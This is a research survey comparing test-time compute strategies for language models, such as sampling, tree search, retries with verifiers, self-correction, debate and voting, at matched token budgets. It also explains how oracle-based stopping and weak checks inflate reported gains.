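*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, the workflow-planning study in the first section, shows how much oracle and selected accuracy can differ at a matched budget. Zhitong Chen and colleagues used DisasterBench, a benchmark in which a model plans a disaster response with 26 specialised tools, such as those for mapping floods or assessing damaged buildings. A plan lists the tools in order and states where each one gets its input. It counts as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-validated plan.

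The experiment compared four methods on 183 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, three of them generated 32 complete plans per task. The fourth combined five kinds of reasoning step, including rephrasing the task and revising a draft, and made about as many calls as the others. All four used a vote to choose which plan to return.

| Method | Tasks with a correct plan among the candidates | Tasks with a correct plan returned | Lost | Tokens per task |
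|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 139 | 121 | 18 | 238,000 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 | 22 | 242,000 |
| Plain sampling with the tree's prompt | 154 | 129 | 25 | 242,000 |
| Search with five kinds of step | 146 | 123 | 23 | 239,000 |

Tree search found a correct plan on 153 tasks, 14 more than plain sampling, for almost the same number of tokens. But the tree search also used a different prompt, so the team ran a control that used plain sampling with the tree search's prompt, the same settings and the same number of requests. The control found a correct plan on 154 tasks. Without it, an equal-cost comparison would have suggested that tree search caused the gain.

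The reason is in the logs. The team had switched off four of the search program's five operations, and the remaining one asked for 32 complete plans without using any earlier plan to guide a later one, which is repeated sampling. The new prompt did make the plans more varied, with about four distinct valid plans per task instead of 2.3, and that variety probably caused the gain.

The improvement in the plans actually returned is less certain. Tree search returned ten more correct plans than plain sampling, a difference of 5.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 11.5. For the control, the difference was 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 9.8.

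### Discovery, validation and selection

Zhitong Chen and colleagues trace each loss to a stage. Discovery asks whether any candidate is correct. Validation discards candidates that break the format, such as a plan that names a nonexistent tool or uses an output before any step has produced it. Selection picks one of the remaining plans. For any set of tasks,

found − returned = lost in validation + lost in the vote + lost in a tie.

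For tree search with GPT-4o-mini, the difference is 153 − 131 = 22, which is the sum 0 + 22 + 0. For the control, it is 154 − 129 = 25, which is the sum 0 + 24 + 1.

The team repeated the analysis with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, giving 11 sets of candidates in total. In each set, 18 to 34 tasks (10–19% of all tasks) failed even though a correct plan was among the candidates. Validation never removed the last correct plan. Of these 289 failures, 265 occurred because a wrong plan received more votes and 24 because of a tie. A stricter format check would therefore not have helped, and a better tie-break would have helped only a little.

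One task required a high-resolution image and two separate analyses of it, one to outline objects and one to find landslides. In plain sampling, 25 of the 32 votes went to a wrong plan that fed the landslide tool the object map instead of the original image. It passed every format check. With the tree's prompt, only one of 32 plans contained the same mistake.

Exact matching can reject correct plans that are written differently, so the team examined 60 of the lost votes. In 57, the winning plan had a real error, either a wrong tool (35) or a wrong flow of information (22). The other three only listed independent steps in a different order. A model proposed these labels and three people confirmed them, which is weaker than labelling from scratch, but an automatic check for reordered steps found the same three.

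More samples did little to close the gap. With eight candidates per task, tree search returned a correct plan for 131 tasks and had one among its candidates for 143. The next 24 candidates, which used three quarters of the token budget, raised the second number to 153 but left the first at 131. Plain sampling got 118 tasks right with its first plan and 121 with all 32. Someone looking only at oracle accuracy would keep adding samples long after they had stopped improving the returned plans.

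In the nine sets other than the prompt-matched controls, the correct plan was among the three most popular plans in 181 of 231 losses. The team therefore gave GPT-4o the task, the top three plans and the tool descriptions, and asked it to choose. In those 181 cases, GPT-4o picked the correct plan 90 times, compared with 66 expected from random choice.

A user can't restrict the verifier to cases where the vote was wrong. When it judged every task with at least two valid plans, it fixed the same 90 errors but overturned 175 correct choices. Across the nine sets, the number of correct plans returned fell from 1,141 of 1,647 to 1,056. For tree search with GPT-4o-mini, the number fell from 131 to 113. Letting the verifier intervene only when the vote was close avoided most of this loss but brought no reliable gain.

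The study covers one benchmark and two fairly small models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger ones. It also provides little evidence about tree search in general, because the version with the apparent advantage did not really search. In a 40-task pilot, a tree search guided by scores returned 31 correct plans and plain sampling returned 32, each using nearly a million tokens per task. That pilot is too small to show whether guided search helps. The prompt-matched control is still worth copying because it takes one extra run and, in this study, removed the whole advantage in discovery.

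### Self-correction that stopped on the right answer

Early work on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again, reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that the experiments behind such gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the retry loop.

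They ran two versions of the procedure, in which the model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. One version ended the loop as soon as the answer was correct, while the other had the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping on the correct answer | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
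| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Some of the differences are small given the number of questions (100 for HotpotQA and 200 for the other GPT-4 tests), but every gain turned into a loss, and GPT-3.5 showed the same reversal on the full GSM8K test set.

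On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than a wrong one with a right one. Using the answer key prevented the harmful changes and allowed the helpful ones. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and asking the model to find problems with its answer seems to have pushed it towards one of them.

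The first version of the paper included a control that makes the point even more clearly. It kept the key as the stopping rule but replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the remaining options. If the first answer is right with probability x, then after j guesses on a five-option question the expected accuracy is

x + (1 − x) · j/4.

Two guesses raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reaches with self-correction. They raise GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reaches with self-correction. Four guesses bring both models to 100%. This control needs no model calls after the first answer, so any paper that reports a loop that uses an answer key on multiple-choice questions could include it.

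Huang and colleagues used models from 2023. They tried three review prompts each with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved on the first answer, although GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each benchmark with the best one. One could still argue that a better prompt would have worked. Their conclusion is limited to reasoning, and they accept that models may judge style or appropriateness better than they judge their own arithmetic.

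Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, concludes that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model, and that it can also work after large-scale fine-tuning. Newer models can still make a good answer worse by revising it, as they did on HealthBench. But a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggested that a model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so adding a final selection call may sometimes work better than improving the stopping rule.

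### What to report

A report that uses the answer key to select should give four figures. The example column is for tree search with GPT-4o-mini.

| Figure | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle accuracy, with k | a ceiling | 83.6%, with 32 plans per task |
| Selected accuracy, with the selection rule | the result | 71.6%, by vote |
| Gap | correct answers found but not returned | 12.0 points |
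| Selector cost | the price of trying to close the gap | about 1,700 tokens per GPT-4o call, which lowered accuracy to 61.7% |

If no selector exists yet, the fourth figure should be an estimate for the selector a user would need, such as an expert's time to read the candidates. The gap also limits that selector's value. If a correct plan is worth $50, a perfect selector in this example would add at most 0.12 × $50 = $6 per task, which easily covers another model call but probably not ten minutes of an expert's time.

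Comparisons between methods should use the same kind of accuracy for both. Comparing the tree's oracle result of 153 tasks with plain sampling's voted result of 121 would suggest a gain of 32 tasks. The gain is ten tasks when both results use voting, and two when both methods also use the same prompt.

Zhitong Chen and colleagues at first left discarded candidates out of one estimate of token use. They had combined part of one run's candidates with all of another's, and counted only the candidates they kept, which used 232,000 tokens per task. The two runs together had used 414,000 tokens per task, about 1.74 times the budget of plain sampling. Similarly, if a loop used the answer key to stop once it was correct, its token count should include the further rounds it would have run without the key.

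## Retries and verification loops

Most checks that users can run, such as unit tests or a model acting as judge, pass some wrong answers. A retry loop stops at the first answer that passes, so if that answer is wrong, the loop returns it without using any remaining tokens to correct it.

### What a retry loop returns

Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, and the check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. An attempt then passes with probability 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.37. A loop that retries until an answer passes makes 1 / 0.37 ≈ 2.7 attempts on average and gets 0.30 / 0.37 ≈ 81% of questions right.

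In general, let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, t the share of correct answers that pass, f the share of wrong answers that pass, and N the cap on attempts. With a = t · p and s = t · p + f · (1 − p),

share of questions answered correctly = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

mean attempts = (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s

The factor a/s is the share of passed answers that are correct, and 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one attempt passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the first formula for a system that draws all N answers and then picks at random among those that pass. A loop that stops at the first pass is equally accurate and makes fewer attempts, though it takes longer because the attempts can't run in parallel.

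With a cap of three attempts, the loop in the example makes 2.0 on average. It returns a correct answer on 61% of questions, a wrong one on 14%, and nothing on the other 25%. A perfect check would have raised the share of correct answers to 66%. In a comparison with voting, which always gives an answer, the unanswered questions must count as failures.

Rejecting correct answers does more harm than passing wrong ones when attempts are few, and the reverse is true when attempts are many. With three attempts, accuracy falls from 61% to 52% if the check also rejects 20% of correct answers, and to 56% if it instead passes 20% of wrong answers. Without a cap on attempts, the same errors lower accuracy from 81% to 77% and 68%, respectively. Iyengar found that when coding agents had only one run per task, using a model to filter their patches lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because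 a rejected correct patch had no replacement.

### Adding the cost of the check

If an attempt costs g and a check costs v, the loop costs (g + v) times the mean number of attempts. Running unit tests usually costs almost nothing compared with a model call, so v is close to zero.

Using a model as the judge costs more. In the earlier price example, an attempt costs $0.0038. A judge that reads the 400-token question and the 300-token solution and writes 50 tokens adds $0.0019. The three-attempt loop then costs $0.0116, about as much as three single calls. The loop gets 61% of these questions right, while a vote over three answers would get between 22% and 36%, depending on how often wrong answers match.

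If the judge also generates 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, each check costs $0.0119 and the loop costs $0.0318, or 8.4 single calls. A vote over eight answers would be right 13% of the time if all the wrong answers matched and 77% if they all differed. The loop is exactly as accurate as before, but it may now lose to voting. (These figures assume that every attempt uses the same prompt. Adding the failed answer and its error message to the next prompt costs more.)

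### Why hard questions produce more false passes

The check in the example passes 10% of wrong answers, however hard the question is. But the model answers hard questions wrong more often, so a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong. The table keeps the same check and the cap of three.

| Attempts that are correct | Passed answers that are correct | Questions with a correct answer returned | Questions with a wrong answer returned | Mean attempts |
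|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 97% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 81% | 61% | 14% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 53% | 25% | 22% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 27% | 2.7 |

Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula therefore gives the wrong result. Suppose a third of the questions have p = 0.8 and the rest have p = 0.05. The average is still 30%, but the loop answers 41% of questions correctly instead of 61%. The formula has to be applied to each question separately and the results averaged.

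Retries help less when problems vary in difficulty, as they do in real benchmarks. Llama-3-8B solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar calculates 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

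### The ceiling for weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false passes on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each adds many hidden tests to an older benchmark. They used the older benchmark's tests to check solutions and the extended tests to determine which solutions were actually correct. They drew at least 200 samples per problem and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

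The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. In one example, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model's program also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

This limits what retries can achieve at any budget. With unlimited attempts, a loop's accuracy equals the accuracy of the answers that pass its check, which was 81% in the first example. That loop can never match a stronger model that gets 85% right in a single call. Several of the weaker models in the study could not match a single call to GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

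The cause was mostly inadequate tests for some problems. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. People wrote all of these tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how tests written by a model would compare.

Stroebl and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of passed answers that are wrong, while Iyengar defines it as the share of wrong answers that pass. Iyengar's rate rises with model ability on HumanEval+, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which at first seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. Both findings can hold because a strong model gives so few wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 97% of its passed answers are correct. For a model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong answers passing,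 only 88% of passed answers are correct.

### How many attempts to allow

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, code with a hidden bug can do more harm than a message that the task failed. If a correct answer is worth B and a wrong one does damage C, another attempt is worthwhile, even when computation is free, only if

share of answers passing at that attempt that are correct > C / (B + C).

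The share of passing answers that are correct falls with each attempt, because answers to easy problems pass early, leaving mostly hard problems for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ is right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the rest, and that a quarter of its wrong answers pass. At these rates, 84% of the answers that pass at the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

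If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50% and the best cap is two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80% and only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 91% and it is better not to use the model.

The team also replayed its real samples, giving one point for a correct program and subtracting up to eight for a wrong one that passed. The best cap on attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main test. For some models, the share of wrong answers rose only slowly with more attempts, which allowed much higher caps when the penalty was small. The team could not explain why the models differed.

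### Which questions to retry

When many questions share one budget, a loop that stops at the first passing answer leaves more attempts for the remaining questions. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget at about the same accuracy. Using the leftover budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points.

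The hardest questions gain little from extra attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes at attempt k + 1 is p · (1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). After nine failures, a question with p = 10% is therefore the best candidate for a tenth attempt, while a tenth attempt at one with p = 0.1% is very unlikely to succeed.

Bae (2026) tested this in *Give Up to Get More*, using stored answers and a perfect check. The baseline gave each unsolved problem one more attempt in turn. On MATH, with a very weak model and an average of 16 attempts per problem, it solved about 14% of problems. Favouring problems that a related model had solved before raised this to about 27%. Difficulty estimates based on the problem text alone added at most 1.7 points in the same setting. Using a related model's past results therefore suits a test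 suite that someone runs repeatedly, but on new questions the baseline is about as good as anything Bae tried.

### The HumanEval experiment of 2024

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, published in July 2024, supports including retries among the baselines. At the time, several complex coding agents were reported to have the best results on HumanEval's 164 problems. The team ran three of these agents and some simple loops five times each.

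The simple loops called GPT-4 up to five times and stopped when a program passed the example tests in the problem description. Hidden tests then graded the result, so the loops used only information a user would have. One version kept the temperature at zero, while the other raised it from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5 to make later attempts more varied.

| Method, using GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
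|---|---|---|
| Single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retries at temperature zero | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Retries with rising temperature | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (notes on each failure) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (step-by-step debugging) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (tree search) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Retrying with rising temperature matched the best agent's accuracy for well under half the price. Reflexion cost over 50% more than these retries and LATS over 50 times as much, and both were less accurate. Most first attempts passed, so the whole loop cost only 27% ($0.52) more than a single call per problem, and it solved about six more problems.

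Another of the team's baselines started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. It cost only $0.27 but scored 85.0%, less than GPT-4 alone. Some of the cheaper models' programs passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones, so the method never sent those problems to GPT-4. With the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, the same method scored slightly higher than GPT-4 alone.

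HumanEval is now too easy to distinguish between current models, and few real tasks come with example tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and debugging might be more useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench, where an agent must fix reported problems in real software projects.

### Harder coding tasks since then

On harder tasks too, the agent program can affect token use much more than the success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three agent programs, each with three models, on 642 software tasks. The choice of agent program explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the simplest program, which offers only a command line, and 1.3 million with one that adds tools for reading, searching and editing files.

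Checking is harder on these tasks because the tests that decide success are hidden. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to check an agent's work on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The results below are for the model MiniMax-M2.7.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three runs, the same model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
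| Three runs, oracle selection | 82.2% | 3.00 |
| Three options at every step, the same model picks one | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Extra options only at doubtful steps, a small trained model picks | 77.2% | 1.09 |

At least one of three runs was correct on 6.7% more of the tasks than a single run, but judging the three to choose one gained only 0.4 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judging three runs gained 1.7 points at 4.2 times the cost.

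The last method in the table uses a verifier with 4 billion parameters. It scores each action that the agent proposes, such as an edit or a command, and requests alternatives only if the score is low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. The method gained 1.7 points with both models, and checking only selected steps took far less compute than checking all of them.

The comparison slightly favors this method. It counts the small verifier as free because the verifier runs locally, even though it reads every step. For MiniMax, the team also chose the score threshold using 202 of the 500 test tasks. The gain is not much larger than the reported spread, which is 1.4 points for the single run and 0.9 for the selective method.

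A better verifier can pick a successful run from several attempts more often. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that using a new trained verifier to pick one of eight runs raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5%. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, so a buyer should also compare the result with a single run of a stronger model. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), the patches chosen by open verifiers trailed the best available ones by 15% with 16 runs, and the gap was still widening.

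Showing a model its failed attempt doesn't always help either. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests models on writing kernels, small programs for AI chips. On one group of tasks, retries that included the error message solved 24%, while independent attempts solved 28%. On 21 problems that both methods failed, successive retries were 88% similar to each other, compared with 36% for independent attempts, which suggests that the model kept revising the same failed approach. An agent that could debug freely solved 27 percentage points more overall than the fixed retries, but it also differed from them in several other ways.

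### A trained verifier against more votes

In maths, the computation spent on checking solutions could instead generate more solutions for a vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on example checks by GPT-4o to check a solution step by step before giving a verdict. The same base model generated the solutions, and they selected the one with the highest average score over several checks.

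If there are S solutions with V checks each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S · (1 + λ · V).

The team allowed checks twice the length of a solution (λ = 2), so a solution with 32 checks uses 65 units of compute, 64 of them for the checks. Earlier papers had compared the methods at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the compute used for checks. By that count, the verifier looks efficient because it matches voting with a quarter as many solutions.

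At equal computation, voting outperformed the verifier over most of the range. On 128 MATH problems, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%, or at most about five problems. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a 5.4% gain required 512 times as much computation.

The verifier was more useful on hard problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, it nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times the computation. On MATH, voting had stopped improving after about 128 solutions, so with a very large budget it may be reasonable to spend the extra computation on checks instead of more votes. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution as the budget grows. Based on their fitted curves, a budget ten times as large should be spent on about 3.7 times as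 many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

### Verifiers that only give a score

A verifier uses much less computation if it outputs only a score, without writing out its reasoning. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution once and output a single number. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model added 2% to the computation. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning used over 50% more computation than generating the solutions did.

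They compared four ways to choose an answer from 32 solutions.

| Choice of answer | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Largest total score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Best average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, the score alone did worse than voting because the 32 solutions often include a wrong one that scores very highly. Combining scores with votes gained 2 to 2.5 points. The extra 2% of computation would produce less than one more vote, so this compares the methods at nearly equal computation. The team's largest reported gain over voting is 5.1%.

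The combined method also beat the verifier that wrote out its reasoning at every budget below the computation needed to generate about 35 solutions. The evidence on AIME is weak, however. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so 2.5 points is less than one problem, and the paper's narrow error bars come from resampling solutions to the same problems. The combined methods also beat voting on the other three benchmarks, which is more convincing.

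A score used to choose among answers can work on one subject and fail on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many verifiers. The highest-scoring answer was right on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when model judges chose. On GPQA's science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

### When checking pays

The evidence supports checking when the check is accurate, is independent of the model's own mistakes, and uses few tokens. A check that adds 2% to token use is easy to justify, but one that uses as many tokens as a solution has to improve accuracy more than sampling another solution for the vote would.

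How accurate the check must be depends on how often the model answers the questions correctly. If the check passes every correct answer, at least half of the answers it passes are correct only when f · (1 − p) is no larger than p, where f is the share of wrong answers it passes and p is the model's success rate. On questions that the model gets right 2% of the time, about half of the answers passed are therefore wrong even if the check passes just 2% of wrong answers. In Bae's experiment, on problem sets with average success rates between 1% and 9%, rejecting 20% of correct answers only slightly reduced the gain from choosing which problems to retry. Passing 2% of wrong answers cut the gain by about 40%, and passing 5% almost eliminated it. Most of the trained scorers that Bae examined barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on hard problems.

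Independence matters most when a system combines several checks. In the first example, adding a second check with the same error rate but unrelated errors would cut false passes from 10% of wrong answers to 1% and raise the share of passed answers that are correct from 81% to 98%. If both checks missed the same mistakes, that share would stay at 81%.

Model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed final accuracy by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates. Repeated checking makes an accepted answer more likely to be correct only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct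 answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

A check that compares only final answers can also miss flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and found flawed reasoning with every model and benchmark they tried. Drawing more samples did not make these flaws rarer, and GPT-4o was poor at spotting them. Matching the final answer is therefore too weak a check for a tutor who needs a valid explanation.

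The values of p, t and f should therefore come from a pilot with labelled answers from the model that will be used. Iyengar's planning method fits them this way, then chooses how many answers to draw and how often to check them. It came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. Changing the model requires a new pilot, because a stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass verification.

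The pilot needs many wrong answers to measure how often they pass verification. If none of 100 wrong answers passes, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, only a quarter of the answers that pass would be correct on questions the model gets right 1% of the time.

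## Self-criticism, debate and combining answers at equal cost

A unit test or a trained verifier adds information that the model did not use when it answered. In self-criticism and debate, the model only reviews its own answer or the answers of other copies of itself. Two studies from July 2026 tested whether this review is a good use of tokens, and they agree about self-criticism but differ about debate.

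### Seven methods against voting

The opening case comes from a larger experiment by Mirzaei, which used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei ran seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which gives 36 comparisons. Each compares a method with voting that generates the same number of tokens. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

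| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
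| Best-of-8, the model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is reliable after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. No method was reliably better than voting, and ten results were reliably worse. After a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remained reliably worse.

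All ten involve a model inspecting its own output. The three methods of this kind trailed voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

Self-Refine lost mostly because it wasted tokens. In five of the six settings, it scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought but generated 4.7 to 6.1 times as many tokens. Forced Reflexion never beat a single chain, and with the 7B model on MATH-500 it scored 63.3%, compared with the chain's 66.7%.

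Debate did better, beating a single chain by 2 to 3 points in all four settings, but voting gained more with the same number of tokens. The evidence against debate is also weaker, because none of its four deficits relative to voting was statistically significant after the correction. With the 3B model, the 95% intervals extend to +1.7 and +2.7 points, so debate could still have a small advantage over voting.

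Maths is also a hard test for self-criticism. A maths answer is either right or wrong, so changing a correct one can only do harm, whereas revision can improve an essay in many small ways.

### Judging or counting the same eight answers

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test because the same eight answers can also be put to a vote, so only the last step differs. Mirzaei's percentages also show how many questions each selection method got right that the other got wrong.

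| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Only the pick was right | Only the vote was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 | 4 |

Counting answers scored higher in every comparison. The gap was 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model and 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, where it is too small to distinguish from zero. On MATH-500, the gap grew to 17.3 points with the 3B model before shrinking.

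The gap closed mainly because the larger model's pick matched the vote more often. On GSM8K, the pick differed from the vote on 30 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When only one of the two was right, it was still usually the vote, which was right on 8 of 11 such questions for the 7B model. To beat a vote, a judge must be right on more than half of these questions, and 11 are too few to show whether a larger model would be. Anyone with stored answers can run the same check on a current model with one judging call per question.

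The prompt may be part of the problem. The smallest model picked the first candidate about three quarters of the time, which suggests that it responded more to position than to quality. Mirzaei did not test a prompt that scores each candidate separately. Trained verifiers can also beat a plain vote, as the last section showed.

Judging looks worse against voting when input tokens are counted. The judge has to read eight full solutions, so best-of-8 used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, while voting used 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei matched the two methods on total tokens, judging's deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model on GSM8K and from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model on MATH-500. At 7B the difference was still indistinguishable from zero. He could not repeat the calculation for self-criticism or debate because he had not stored the intermediate messages,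 but those methods also reread text that voting never sends to the model.

Judging did better in one analysis. The limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off many MATH-500 solutions, so Mirzaei repeated the comparison on the 109 questions that every method had answered with the 7B model. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead, a statistically significant lead. In the same check with the 3B model, planning first went from 4.9 to 8.5 points ahead, and its lead also became significant. These questions are easier than average, so the check doesn't overturn the results in the main table. But the finding that no method was reliably better depends partly on how the analysis treats unfinished answers.

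### Loops that silently do not run

In the published version of Reflexion, the model retries only if its self-check marks its answer wrong. The 1.5B model marked all 300 of its answers correct, although 120 were wrong, so it never retried. Its Reflexion row therefore shows the results of a single chain of thought plus a short self-check, which look good because a single chain uses few tokens.

With the 3B model, the same program stopped immediately on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. Mirzaei added the forced version, his own variant that always retries three times, to test whether reflection helps when it happens. Its poor results are therefore evidence against reflection itself, not against the published method.

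In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen3-8B with reasoning on changed only 2.2–6.1% of its answers during debate, compared with 42–90% for non-reasoning models of similar size. In one test, debate raised the reasoning model's accuracy from 85% to 90% but used 14.6 times as many tokens as a single agent.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes a failure specific to debate. Each round makes the prompt longer, and with models that reason at length, the prompt can fill the context window and leave no room for an answer. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93–100% of the final answers on three tasks were empty, and the grading program counted them as wrong. Over 276 paired comparisons, debate at first scored 1.84 points below voting, but the gap fell to 0.06 points after the team repeated the affected runs with a larger window.

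Analysis code can also remove a method's key step. Mirzaei's program at first scored best-of-8 by a vote over the eight stored candidates instead of by the model's pick, so best-of-8 seemed to beat voting by 0.3 to 3.2 points. He noticed only because its accuracy matched the vote's to the decimal place.

These failures don't show up in final accuracy, but they can show up in a log of how often the loop ran, how many answers it changed and how many answers were empty.

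### A larger model and 34 configurations

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a different conclusion about debate. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and tried 34 configurations. The table gives each method's best result with up to about 20 times the computing time of a single chain. The intervals come from the paper's formula.

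| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | | 64.3% | 61.3–67.3% |
| Voting | 10 answers | 68.7% | 65.8–71.6% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 67.2–72.8% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% | 68.6–74.2% |

Self-refinement scored below a single chain at every length tested, which agrees with Mirzaei's results. The mixture used only copies of Llama, so its gain did not come from combining different models.

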